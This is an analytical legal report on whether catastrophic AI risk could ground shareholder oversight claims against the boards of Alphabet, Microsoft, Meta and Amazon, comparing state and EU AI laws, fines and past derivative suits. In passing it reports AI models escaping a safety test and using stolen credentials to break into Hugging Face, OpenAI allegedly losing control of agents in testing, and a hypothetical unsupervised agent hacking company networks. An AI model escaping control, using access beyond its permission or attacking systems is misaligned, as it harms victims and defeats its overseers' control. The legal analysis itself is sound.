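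In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a safety test and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Two members of Congress soon introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a model that had escaped control. The episode also shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. If an incident causes no death, injury or catastrophe, a developer has to report it only if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Deception in a test meant to provoke it doesn't count.

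The federal government could also override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

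In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed barring states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Their draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft in September would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December.

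Federal preemption would not necessarily hurt stockholders. Under either draft, they could no longer rely on SB 53, but they could cite a federal duty covering the same danger. The Senate version would also give the government a power closer to the FAA's.

### Which of the four companies these laws reach

All four companies meet the revenue test. Meta, which has the lowest revenue of the four, takes in $500 million in less than a day. The computation test is harder to check because developers rarely publish how much computation they use.

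Alphabet almost certainly passes it, since Google's Gemini models compete with the most capable in the world. Meta probably does too. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder a frontier model, but he was not applying a legal definition, and a large model may not meet every law's definition. Meta said it used about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. A new model trained with that much computation would be above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's.

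The evidence is weaker for Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models but also sell many developed by other companies. All four companies had published a frontier safety framework by early 2025, before any law required one. This suggests that each expected to build models of this kind, but it does not show that each has used enough computation.

The EU's law is more likely to cover all four companies because its threshold is lower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply when a company builds a model into its own products or uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. Meta could therefore be a provider even if it offered Muse Wonder only inside its own apps in Europe.

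Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and Meta refused. Signing is one way to show compliance. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting its duties. Refusing to sign is lawful, but Meta's directors would find it hard to claim that they didn't know about the rules.

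The three laws impose few duties on a company for models it only hosts or resells. In California and New York, the main duties fall on whoever trained the model. In the EU, companies that modify someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases. When Amazon sells access to Claude or Microsoft builds Copilot on an OpenAI model, most of these duties normally stay with Anthropic or OpenAI.

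A plaintiff might instead turn to the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Frantz Ward reports that the commission treated the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as responsible for the results of an AI facial recognition tool, even though another company had built it. A similar argument failed in the Marriott case. General consumer protection statutes were enough in the Regions case, but there the board had received a specific warning that the bank was breaking the law. A plaintiff suing over AI would probably also need to show that the board had received such a warning.

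### How AI rules compare with aviation and food rules

Strine and Zurn relied partly on regulation in finding that food and airplane safety were mission critical. The table compares regulators' powers over airplanes, food and frontier models.

| | Permission before sale | Inspection | Power to stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, FAA | Approval of the design and a certificate for each airplane | Inspectors oversee factories | Can ground planes and cap production |
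| Food, FDA and states | Plants register, but most foods need no approval | Federal and state inspectors visit plants | FDA can order recalls and suspend a plant's registration |
| Frontier models, California | None | The state reviews reports | None in SB 53 |
| Frontier models, New York from 2027 | A disclosure statement | The state reviews reports and can require more | No express power over dangerous models |
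| Frontier models, EU | None | The Commission can demand access and evaluate a model | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| Frontier models, US government | None | Voluntary testing | Export controls, used in June 2026 |

Catastrophic AI risk could be mission critical even without a licensing requirement. Food safety was mission critical at Blue Bell, although the FDA did not approve the company's ice cream before it was sold.

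Inspection is the bigger difference. Inspectors visited Blue Bell's plants year after year and recorded specific problems, which Marchand could cite in his complaint. American regulators of frontier models mostly read what developers send them. The European Commission can examine the models themselves, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

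Frontier AI also has no single dominant regulator. A developer may report to an emergency agency in California, a financial regulator in New York and the AI Office in Brussels, while the US government can intervene through export controls. Frontier AI therefore fits poorly with King's version of the test, which looks for one primary regulator. But AmerisourceBergen's syringe pharmacy also fit poorly and was still considered "mission critical" in 2020.

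### A $1 million penalty and a fine based on turnover

California's penalties are trivial for these companies, but the EU's could be large because they grow with a company's total revenue, including from businesses unrelated to AI. The table shows each company's revenue and operating profit for July to September 2026 multiplied by four, without deducting Meta's settlement charge from its profit.

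| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to take in $1 million, SB 53's maximum per violation | 62 seconds | 86 seconds | 123 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Maximum EU fine, 3% of yearly revenue | $15.3 billion | $11.1 billion | $7.8 billion | $24.2 billion |
| Maximum EU fine as a share of yearly operating profit | 9% | 6% | 8% | 22% |

California would have to impose its maximum penalty about 24,000 times to match the EU's maximum fine for Amazon. For the same violation, a developer that only sold AI models and had $10 billion in revenue would face an EU fine of at most $300 million, about one-eightieth of Amazon's maximum. About $18.7 billion of Amazon's maximum comes from its sales outside AWS, which are mostly retail. Because retail has thin profit margins, a fine based on revenue also takes a larger share of Amazon's profit than of Alphabet's, Microsoft's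 or Meta's.

These figures assume that the Commission would count the whole group's revenue, as it does when it caps fines in competition cases. But Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, so a company whose subsidiary supplies the model could argue that only the subsidiary's revenue counts. The figures are also maximums, and a fine must be proportionate to the violation. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. By early December 2026, the Commission had held the power to impose these fines for only four months.

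Still, a company's other businesses raise the possible penalty for breaking the EU's AI rules. This partly reverses the usual argument under Delaware law, where directors can cite those businesses as evidence that frontier AI is a small part of what they oversee.

An EU fine could also give stockholders a simpler case than a catastrophe would. If the Commission imposed a large fine on a company for refusing to give it access to a model, the fine would be the company's loss, and stockholders would not need to prove that the model had hurt anyone. They would still have to show that the directors knew about the refusal or had consciously failed to oversee compliance with the AI rules.

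### Is it a central compliance risk?

Catastrophic risk is now a legal compliance matter for any company that trains a large enough model. A plaintiff arguing that it is also a central one could start with how specific the laws are. Laws in California and New York define the risk, set a threshold that only the largest models meet, and require developers to plan for it. Directors of a company covered by these laws can hardly claim they were never told the subject was important. The laws are also much more specific than the general statutes behind the overdraft claim in *Brewer v. Turner*, where McCormick found it conceivable that the risk was central.

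Defense lawyers would answer that a company with hundreds of thousands of employees has to follow thousands of specific rules, most of which never reach the board. The AI laws mainly require documents, and a maximum penalty of $1 million suggests that California's legislature did not see a violation as a threat to a large company. Overdraft fees were also part of Regions' daily business as a retail bank, while training a frontier model might be a small part of Amazon's or Microsoft's business.

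The low penalties hurt a plaintiff's case less than they first appear to. Under *Massey*, directors may not treat a fine as the price of breaking the law, so its size has little bearing on whether they may ignore a known violation. The size matters more to a reporting-system claim, which depends on whether directors would have noticed the subject in the first place. The EU's rules help a plaintiff with such a claim more than California's do, because directors are likely to hear about a possible fine of several billion dollars.

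The plaintiff has the better argument against a company that clearly trains frontier models, such as Alphabet, though no court has yet ruled on the question. The argument is much weaker against a company whose exposure comes mainly from reselling other developers' models.

Even a central compliance duty may not cover the catastrophe itself. A developer may comply fully with SB 53 by publishing a framework, following it, making no misleading statements and filing every report on time, and its model could still help someone kill thousands of people. Its stockholders would then have to point to some other violation, such as a failure to mitigate the risk as the EU requires, or they would be left with a claim about business risk.

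## The four companies' boards: governing law, past oversight suits and stated responsibility for AI

The law of the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its board, so the state of incorporation partly determines whether stockholders could use the new AI laws against the company's directors. Alphabet has been a Delaware corporation since 2015 and Amazon since 1996, and neither is known to have reincorporated elsewhere. Microsoft is a Washington corporation.

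Meta has talked with Texas officials about moving its incorporation out of Delaware, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025). Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) still listed Delaware as its state of incorporation in May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other stockholders could not block a move by voting against it.

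### Microsoft and Washington law

Delaware decisions do not bind Washington's courts, but those courts have relied heavily on them. In *In re F5 Networks* (2009), a case about backdated stock options, the Washington Supreme Court adopted Delaware's test for demand futility. Federal judges in Seattle have also looked to Delaware cases when no Washington decision addressed an issue. A stockholder suing Microsoft's directors would therefore probably cite *Caremark* and *Marchand*, and the judge would probably take them seriously.

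The larger difference is how far a company can protect its directors from damages. Delaware does not allow a charter clause to excuse disloyalty or conduct that is not in good faith. Washington's statute has a shorter list of exceptions. A clause there cannot cover intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, unlawful payouts to stockholders or a benefit the director had no right to. Microsoft's articles of incorporation include such a clause.

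The clause would not help Microsoft's directors if they knew that the company was breaking an AI safety law and let it continue, but it might help them against a reporting-system claim. Under Delaware law, a board acts in bad faith if it consciously makes no effort to monitor a mission critical risk. Under Washington law, the stockholder would also have to persuade a judge that such neglect is intentional misconduct. A judge might well agree, since the neglect has to be conscious under either state's law, but Microsoft's directors would still have an argument that directors of the other three companies do not.

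### Meta's privacy case

Of the four boards, Meta's has come closest to a judgment on oversight, in a case about user data. In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled a privacy investigation by accepting a consent order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2018, after news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users, the FTC announced that it was investigating whether the company had complied with the order. The company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

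Stockholders began suing in April 2018. According to the settlement papers in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), some of them went to trial for access to the company's records and received 33,888 pages. Their eventual 412-page complaint alleged that Zuckerberg, the former operating chief Sheryl Sandberg and other directors had ignored repeated violations of the 2012 order. The stockholders also alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

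Vice Chancellor Laster refused to dismiss the oversight claims in May 2023. The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports that he described the complaint as a detailed story of "recidivist lawbreaking". He also doubted that a majority of the board would confront Zuckerberg, since many directors had close personal ties to him. As SecurityWeek noted, Laster had to accept the complaint's allegations as true at that stage.

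The stockholders then obtained more than 9 million pages of documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath. Four attempts at mediation failed. The trial opened before Chancellor McCormick on July 16, 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle the next morning. The defendants' insurers were to pay the $190 million, less than 4% of the FTC penalty, and the defendants admitted nothing. The court approved the deal on April 7, 2026, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026).

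Meta also agreed to give a board committee quarterly summaries of privacy problems that employees report through the company's hotline, and to end Zuckerberg's authority to decide whether other directors have conflicts of interest.

Privacy was central to Facebook's business. The company sold advertising, and Laster said it had become an "information bank and broker" that traded users' data for advertising money. But the claim survived mainly because the directors allegedly knew the company was violating duties set out in a federal order and let the violations continue. Reports of the ruling mention no argument that Meta was too large or varied for its board to follow the subject. That argument would have been weak, since advertising brought in nearly all of Meta's revenue.

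None of the four companies is known to be under a comparable order on catastrophic AI risk. The nearest equivalent is a company's own safety framework, which California now requires large developers to follow. A framework gives a plaintiff weaker evidence than a consent order, because the company wrote it and can revise it. A framework also doesn't imply wrongdoing by the company, whereas the FTC's order followed an investigation.

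### Other suits against Meta's directors

Ten weeks before the privacy ruling, Laster dismissed another red-flag suit, in which a Pennsylvania transit agency's pension fund alleged that Meta's leaders had ignored signs of antitrust trouble in the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Laster called the complaint difficult to follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Claim Over Red Flags in Instagram, WhatsApp Buy* (2023). Ownership of two of its main products was central to Meta's business, so a subject's centrality does not explain why this suit failed and the privacy suit survived.

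A third suit raises the question of whether investors can sue before a company has suffered serious losses, which would also matter in suits over AI. In March 2023 four institutional investors accused Meta's directors and officers of doing too little to stop human trafficking on the company's platforms. According to The D&O Diary, they appeared to have modeled the complaint on Laster's McDonald's decisions of that year. Meta answered that it had not suffered the "corporate trauma" that Delaware law requires, and that the investors were speculating about future losses. Fortune (2024) reported that the investors pointed to a fall in the share price, damage to Meta's reputation and heavy legal costs.

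The investors' best answer is that the company itself paid the legal costs. The Court of Chancery later paused the suit while related cases continued in California and Texas, according to Law360's *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*. A stockholder who sued over weak AI safety practices before anyone was hurt would probably face the same defense. Such a suit would be stronger if a regulator had already fined the company.

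In November 2026 the CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a news item about a fiduciary duty challenge in Delaware to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI. The dispute appears to concern financing rather than what the models can do.

### Suits against Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet's most important settlement of this kind concerned antitrust law. Stockholders led by two Michigan pension funds sued its directors and executives in federal court in California, alleging that they had exposed the company to liability over search, advertising technology, Android and its app store. In May 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend at least $500 million on compliance over ten years. The minimum averages $50 million a year, which is less than three hours of Alphabet's operating profit at its latest rate.

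The settlement's changes to Alphabet's structure matter more than the money. The company agreed to create a board committee for risk and compliance, which would take over work from the audit committee, and a committee of senior vice presidents, reporting to Sundar Pichai, to handle regulatory problems. The reforms must stay in place for at least four years. Alphabet denied wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court decided whether its directors were liable.

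Search and advertising are Alphabet's core businesses, so the plaintiffs had little need to argue that the risk was central. An earlier suit involved a much smaller activity. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million to the US government for running advertisements from Canadian pharmacies that sold drugs illegally to Americans. Stockholders sued over the directors' role, and Google settled by agreeing to spend $250 million over five years on fighting such advertisers. Like AmerisourceBergen's syringe pharmacy, these advertisements were a small part of the company's business but led to a disproportionately large penalty. This suit also settled, so it doesn't establish that such a small part of a business can be mission critical.

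The leading Microsoft case arose from the company's failure to keep a 2009 promise to the European Commission that it would show European users of Windows a menu of competing web browsers. An update to Windows 7 left the menu out from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. In March 2013 the Commission fined the company €561 million, about 1% of a year's revenue.

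Kim Barovic, a stockholder, asked Microsoft's board to investigate and to sue whoever was responsible. The board replied that it had found no breach of duty. She then sued in federal court in Seattle (*Barovic v. Ballmer*, 2014). Because she had asked the board first, the dispute concerned its refusal to sue, as in the Exxon suit, and not how central the risk was. The case also came five years before *Marchand*, so neither side argued about whether the risk was "mission critical".

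The facts can support either side on whether the browser menu was central to Microsoft's business. Windows was one of the company's most important products, but the menu was a minor feature shown in one region. It became important because of Microsoft's written promise to a regulator. The same could happen with AI if the Commission accepted a company's promise to restrict a model and the company then broke that promise. Even if the promise concerned a small product, directors would have trouble saying that nobody had told them it mattered.

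Amazon has a shorter record of oversight suits, and no such claim against its directors is known to have reached trial. The Wong Leung trust, a stockholder, sued to inspect Amazon's records for evidence of antitrust violations, citing actions by American and European regulators. Laster ruled in May 2025 that the trust had shown a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which is a low standard. The case was only a request for documents, but the Blue Bell and Meta suits both relied on records that stockholders had obtained this way.

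A pension fund sued Amazon's directors in 2023 over satellite launch contracts with Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. That suit challenged a decision the board made, so it offers little guidance on what a board has to monitor.

No ruling in these disputes depended on the company having too many businesses for its directors to follow. This does little to help a plaintiff suing over AI, because most of the suits concerned the companies' main products and several settled.

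### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

Catastrophic AI risk matters mainly because of the harm it could do to the public. A 2024 decision limits how far stockholders can claim that Meta's directors have a duty to address that harm.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that most of the company's investors own shares in many companies, so their returns depend on the economy as a whole. Because directors owe duties to stockholders, he said, Meta's directors had to consider how their decisions affected the whole economy, including harms that cost Meta nothing. If the court thought this went too far, he suggested trying the rule only on companies large enough to affect the economy, with Meta as the obvious example.

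Laster (2024) dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to the particular company they serve and to its stockholders as investors in that company. He thought this so basic that Delaware's courts had never needed to spell it out. McRitchie had found a real problem, which economists call an externality. A factory, for example, can profit from pollution that harms its neighbors. But Laster noted that regulation and taxes can deal with such harms, and he was not convinced that a new duty for directors would work better. He added that a company can adopt a different rule in its charter.

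Suppose a Meta model causes damage that hurts all four companies, and an index fund loses money on its shares in each. Under *McRitchie*, Meta's directors did not have to weigh the fund's losses on the other three when they decided to release the model. An oversight claim against them would have to start with the loss to Meta.

This makes it harder to argue that a risk is mission critical simply because it threatens society. Danger to the public is still relevant because it can lead to lawsuits, fines and restrictions that harm the company. It can also show what the directors must have known, as it did at Blue Bell. *McRitchie* also does not permit a company to break the law, even when the harm falls on outsiders.

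### What Meta's committees oversee

A company's own documents can show what its directors thought important. Meta's are especially useful because one committee oversees both privacy and generative AI but has very different duties for each.

Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) sets out a detailed system for privacy, largely because of the order that followed the $5 billion penalty:

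- management briefs the committee every quarter on privacy risks, including old ones that persist;
- an outside assessor also reports every quarter and meets the directors without management present;
- only a majority of the committee can remove the employee responsible for the privacy program.

The same charter mentions generative AI once, in a list of product compliance subjects that also includes cybersecurity and the health of young users. The committee must review the company's general compliance program at least once a year, but the charter does not require regular reports on AI in particular, and it does not mention catastrophic risk. The chair reports to the full board "periodically".

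The charter sets only a minimum, and the committee may hear about AI far more often than it requires. The committee's members would have a reasonable defense to a reporting-system claim, since SolarWinds's directors won with two committees and a single recorded briefing. The plaintiff would reply that the same directors knew how to monitor a risk seriously because they had done so for privacy. That comparison would embarrass the board but would not show bad faith, because a federal order required most of the privacy system, and directors may decide that a subject without such an order needs less monitoring.

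The wording on AI has also become narrower. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) included "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation" in the committee's work on product compliance. When Meta merged that committee into the new one a year later, the wording became "generative AI". The older wording covered development more clearly, and some of the gravest risks arise before a model becomes a product, for example if it is stolen or escapes control during testing. The change may only be tidier drafting.

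Responsibility for development might instead fall to Meta's Risk & Strategy Committee. The *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) covers technology and product development, and the committee advises the board on balancing growth against the company's "risk exposures". The charter doesn't mention AI or any specific danger. In 2026 Charles Songhurst, a technology investor, chaired the committee, and its other members included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

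Meta's board has described its work on frontier models mostly in commercial terms. In a letter to stockholders in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, said the board had actively overseen the company's AI strategy, including "the development of frontier models", hiring and data centers. He discussed safety in a separate passage about young users and abuse on the company's platforms. The letter is good evidence that directors regularly hear about frontier models, but weak evidence that they hear about the dangers. However, a short letter to investors leaves out a great deal.

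### Safety frameworks and the other three boards

All four companies had published frontier safety frameworks by early 2025, and these are much more explicit about catastrophe. The table compares those early versions with each board's arrangements for AI.

| | Board's arrangements for AI | Dangers named in the framework | Who decides under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Board opposed a 2024 proposal to add AI to the audit committee's charter; 2025 settlement requires a risk and compliance committee | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that deceive their overseers | Internal safety and compliance councils |
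| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Meta | Audit & Privacy Committee oversees generative AI as part of product compliance | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Senior managers |
| Amazon | Board opposed a 2024 proposal for a separate AI committee | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Senior leaders, with reports to the head of model development and the chief security officer |

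These frameworks are strong evidence that the companies considered the risk severe. Meta's framework, for example, committed the company to stop developing a model if the risk was critical and Meta could not reduce it enough. A company with such a commitment will struggle to argue later that nobody there thought the danger was serious.

But none of the four gave the decision to the board of directors. This helps a plaintiff because, at Blue Bell, controls that belonged only to management did not count as board-level oversight. It also makes the plaintiff's case harder, because a document written and applied by managers does not prove that directors read it. A plaintiff would want minutes showing that the board had approved the framework or received results from it. Those minutes would prove that directors knew about the risk, but would also be the directors' best evidence that they had tried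 to monitor it.

Annual reports are less useful. Microsoft, for example, warns investors that problems with AI could damage its reputation, weaken its competitive position or expose it to liability. Companies list dozens of such risks, partly to protect themselves from securities suits. A warning that could appear in almost any technology company's report does not show that a risk is central. A description of one dangerous capability, with the result of a test for it, would be much more useful.

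### Stockholder proposals

Investors have repeatedly asked these boards to do more about AI, and the boards have opposed these requests. In May 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, proposed that Amazon create a board committee on AI, and about 10% of votes supported the proposal. The next month about 7% of votes at Alphabet supported a proposal to give the company's audit committee responsibility for AI. Alphabet's founders hold about half the votes, so support among other stockholders was at least twice as high.

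Microsoft has no controlling stockholder, so its votes are easier to interpret. A proposal for a report on misinformation from AI won about 21% of the vote in December 2023. A year later, about 36% supported a proposal for a report on the data Microsoft uses to train AI. That is high for a proposal the board opposes, but it concerned data rather than catastrophic risk.

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, stockholders voted on ten stockholder proposals, two of which directly concerned AI. The National Legal and Policy Center requested a report on the use of improper data in AI development, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). The other AI proposal was for an assessment of how Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbots. Neither dealt with mass casualties or loss of control over a model. All ten proposals failed, as was almost certain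 once Zuckerberg opposed them.

A risk can still be mission critical if stockholders reject a proposal about it, because directors' duties do not depend on the vote. Strong support for a proposal does not create a red flag, since most proposals raise general concerns, like the public warnings about hacking that did not help SolarWinds's stockholders in their oversight suit.

The board's written reply may be more useful to a plaintiff than the vote. Meta opposed the data proposal by saying that its board already oversaw AI data practices, mainly through the Audit & Privacy Committee. Directors who say this accept responsibility for overseeing the subject. If the committee's minutes showed no discussion of it, a judge could more easily infer that the directors consciously neglected it. The reply would help the directors if the minutes showed regular discussion.

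### How much a company's own words prove

Specific statements that reached the directors should count most when a court asks whether a risk is central. A framework that describes how a model could help someone build a biological weapon is more specific than a charter entry on generative AI, but the directors are more certain to have seen the charter. The best evidence would be both specific and certain to have reached the directors, such as a board presentation on a model that had come close to one of the framework's limits.

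Even that would not show that the directors had done anything wrong, just as ranking cybersecurity first did not expose Marriott's directors to liability. Treating every frank statement about danger as an admission would also give companies a reason to be vaguer. California's publication requirement only partly limits this, because developers choose most of the wording.

A charter that does not mention catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. The board may never discuss the risk, or it may discuss it so often in full meetings that no committee needs the task. A stockholder would need the board's minutes to know which is true.

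## Applying the test: a worked oversight claim against each kind of company

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), and that still appears to be true in early December. Judges who hear such a claim will have to reason from cases about ice cream, airplanes and drugs. A hypothetical case can show where that reasoning would help each side.

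### Rulings and suits so far

In the closest Delaware decision, the Court of Chancery in 2024 dismissed a derivative suit accusing a telecommunications company of failing to stop its parent from centralizing customer data to train AI (Law360, *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile*, 2024). McCormick has since ruled on false claims about an AI product, but that dispute was about deceiving investors (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026).

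Stockholders have begun to sue boards over AI. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen brought a derivative suit in a California federal court against Alphabet's ten directors and three other executives. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Rosen accuses them of letting Google train its models on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. Rosen wants damages, the return of executives' pay, and changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. Alphabet had not responded by the end of the month.

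The California judge would normally apply Delaware law to the directors' duties, so the suit could produce the first ruling on how one of the four boards handled AI. It may reveal little about catastrophic risk, though, because Rosen alleges that Alphabet's leaders adopted an unlawful strategy. Under *Massey*, that would be disloyal whether or not the subject was central to the company.

Rosen had filed a similar suit against Apple's leaders in August. Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) describes a wave of lawsuits against AI developers as "blazing red flags". Lawsuits against other companies resemble the industry-wide warnings that did not help SolarWinds's stockholders, though authors and video makers have also sued Apple itself. Apple is a California corporation, and California law does not let a charter clause protect directors who recklessly disregard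 a serious risk or whose unexcused inattention amounts to abdicating their duty. A win against Apple's directors would not show that Rosen could meet Delaware's stricter standard.

Two other disputes concern AI companies but not the dangers of their models. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes a securities suit over a fall in Microsoft's share price. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, argue that Nvidia's directors could face an oversight claim over chips that may have reached China despite export controls. They think a board must watch for risks that could destroy the company, even unforeseeable ones. That goes further than the cases do, because directors can't consciously ignore a risk they couldn't have foreseen.

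The closest real event to a catastrophic failure has led to a suit by a state, not by stockholders. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the site over two and a half days, and that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. He is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

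Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A stockholder would have to show that those warnings reached the directors, but Bonta's suit could help by making internal documents public.

Four advocacy groups also asked a California judge in November for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the defendants "the Frontier AI Companies", a group that does not include Microsoft or Amazon.

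### What commentators argue

Most legal advice on AI and the duty of oversight is for companies that use AI, not those that build frontier models. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) opens with a company whose staff let an AI tool draft answers for an earnings call and failed to catch an error. The firm warns that AI has no regulatory baseline to reassure directors that they have done enough. That warning is fair for a retailer adopting a chatbot but fits a frontier developer less well, because SB 53 specifies what large developers must publish and report.

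MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises boards to ask for an inventory of the company's AI uses, rank them by risk and give the mission critical ones the most attention. It also recommends keeping minutes that show directors asked questions and directed action.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera considers companies that rely on AI to detect fraud, money laundering or security breaches. He argues that AI leaves the bad-faith standard unchanged but alters the evidence. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that their software never raised, but if they learn that the software is missing problems and do nothing, a judge may infer bad faith. Matera thinks AI can become mission critical when a company depends on it to obey the law. He is concerned with compliance failures, not with models that cause mass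 harm.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training methods that produce its own abilities, with little human review. It covers both builders and users of such systems. A logistics company whose routing software rewrites itself overnight might qualify, and the post suggests it could be a cleaner test case than a research laboratory.

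The post also makes the most direct argument that a diversified company can have a mission critical AI risk. If ten product lines run on one self-improving system, a failure spreads to all ten, so the company is more exposed than one with a single product. The post acknowledges that no court has said so.

The post also argues, less convincingly, that because monitoring is expensive, a company that skips it has made a deliberate economic choice, which makes bad faith easier to prove. Courts usually protect deliberate choices about spending, and a choice becomes disloyal only when directors know that it breaks the law or abandons their duty. The post nearly concedes this when it advises companies' lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance obligation.

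### An invented cyberattack

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent a broad goal and leaves it to work alone. The agent breaks into the networks of several large companies and causes $2 billion of damage, but nobody dies. The company that supplied the agent loses $5 billion: $2 billion in compensation to the victims and $3 billion in refunds, canceled contracts and the cost of taking the agent offline. Stockholders obtain the board's minutes and bring an oversight claim. Because the company has the usual charter clause, the stockholders must plead bad faith.

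The attack fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because nobody supervised the agent. If a hacker had directed every step, the same $2 billion of damage would fall outside that part of the law.

The table compares the four large companies with a developer that sells only AI and has yearly revenue of $10 billion. It lists Amazon and Microsoft twice because each sells both its own models and models from partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

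| | AI-only developer | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon or Microsoft, own model | Amazon or Microsoft, partner's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business at stake | All of it | Google Cloud (27% of operating profit) and part of Search | Little direct revenue, very large investment | No published figure, probably small | No published figure, probably larger |
| The $5 billion loss | Half a year's revenue | 3% of yearly operating profit | 5% | 4% at Amazon, 3% at Microsoft | 4% at Amazon, 3% at Microsoft |
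| Frontier AI laws | Apply | Almost certainly apply | Probably apply | Depends on computation used in training | Mostly bind the partner |
| Could the attack close the company? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Company's own words | Safety filings and framework | Framework names cyberattacks | Framework names cyberattacks | Framework names cyberattacks | Partner's framework covers the model |
| Mission critical? | Almost certainly | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not | Very unlikely |

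Danger to life does not distinguish the companies from one another, since this attack killed nobody. The defendants would argue that the risk is therefore less like listeria or an airplane crash. The plaintiff could reply that a judge should ask how serious the risk looked before the attack, when the same model might also have helped someone make a weapon. That reply is sound, because centrality is evidence of what directors must have known, and they could not have known which disaster would come first.

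### The AI-only developer

This developer is in much the same position as Blue Bell or Clovis. All its revenue depends on customers and governments trusting its models, and its own statements would make it hard to deny that the directors understood the danger. According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic told investors in its registration statement for a public share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Federal law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a statement.

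The defendants would probably accept that the risk is mission critical and dispute bad faith instead, relying on the SolarWinds case. The plaintiff would answer that SolarWinds was the victim of Russian hackers and that its stockholders could not identify any law it had broken. Here the company's own product carried out the attack while a customer was using it as sold, and a statute required the developer to plan for that danger. These differences are real, but they help the plaintiff much less if the company complied with the statute.

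### Alphabet

The plaintiff's boldest argument, taken from Stanford Law School, would be that a flaw in Gemini is a flaw in the whole company because Gemini is part of Search, the cloud business and much else. Alphabet's directors could respond that Will did not call hacking mission critical at Marriott, even though it threatened everything the company did. They could add that in this case one agent failed while Search kept working.

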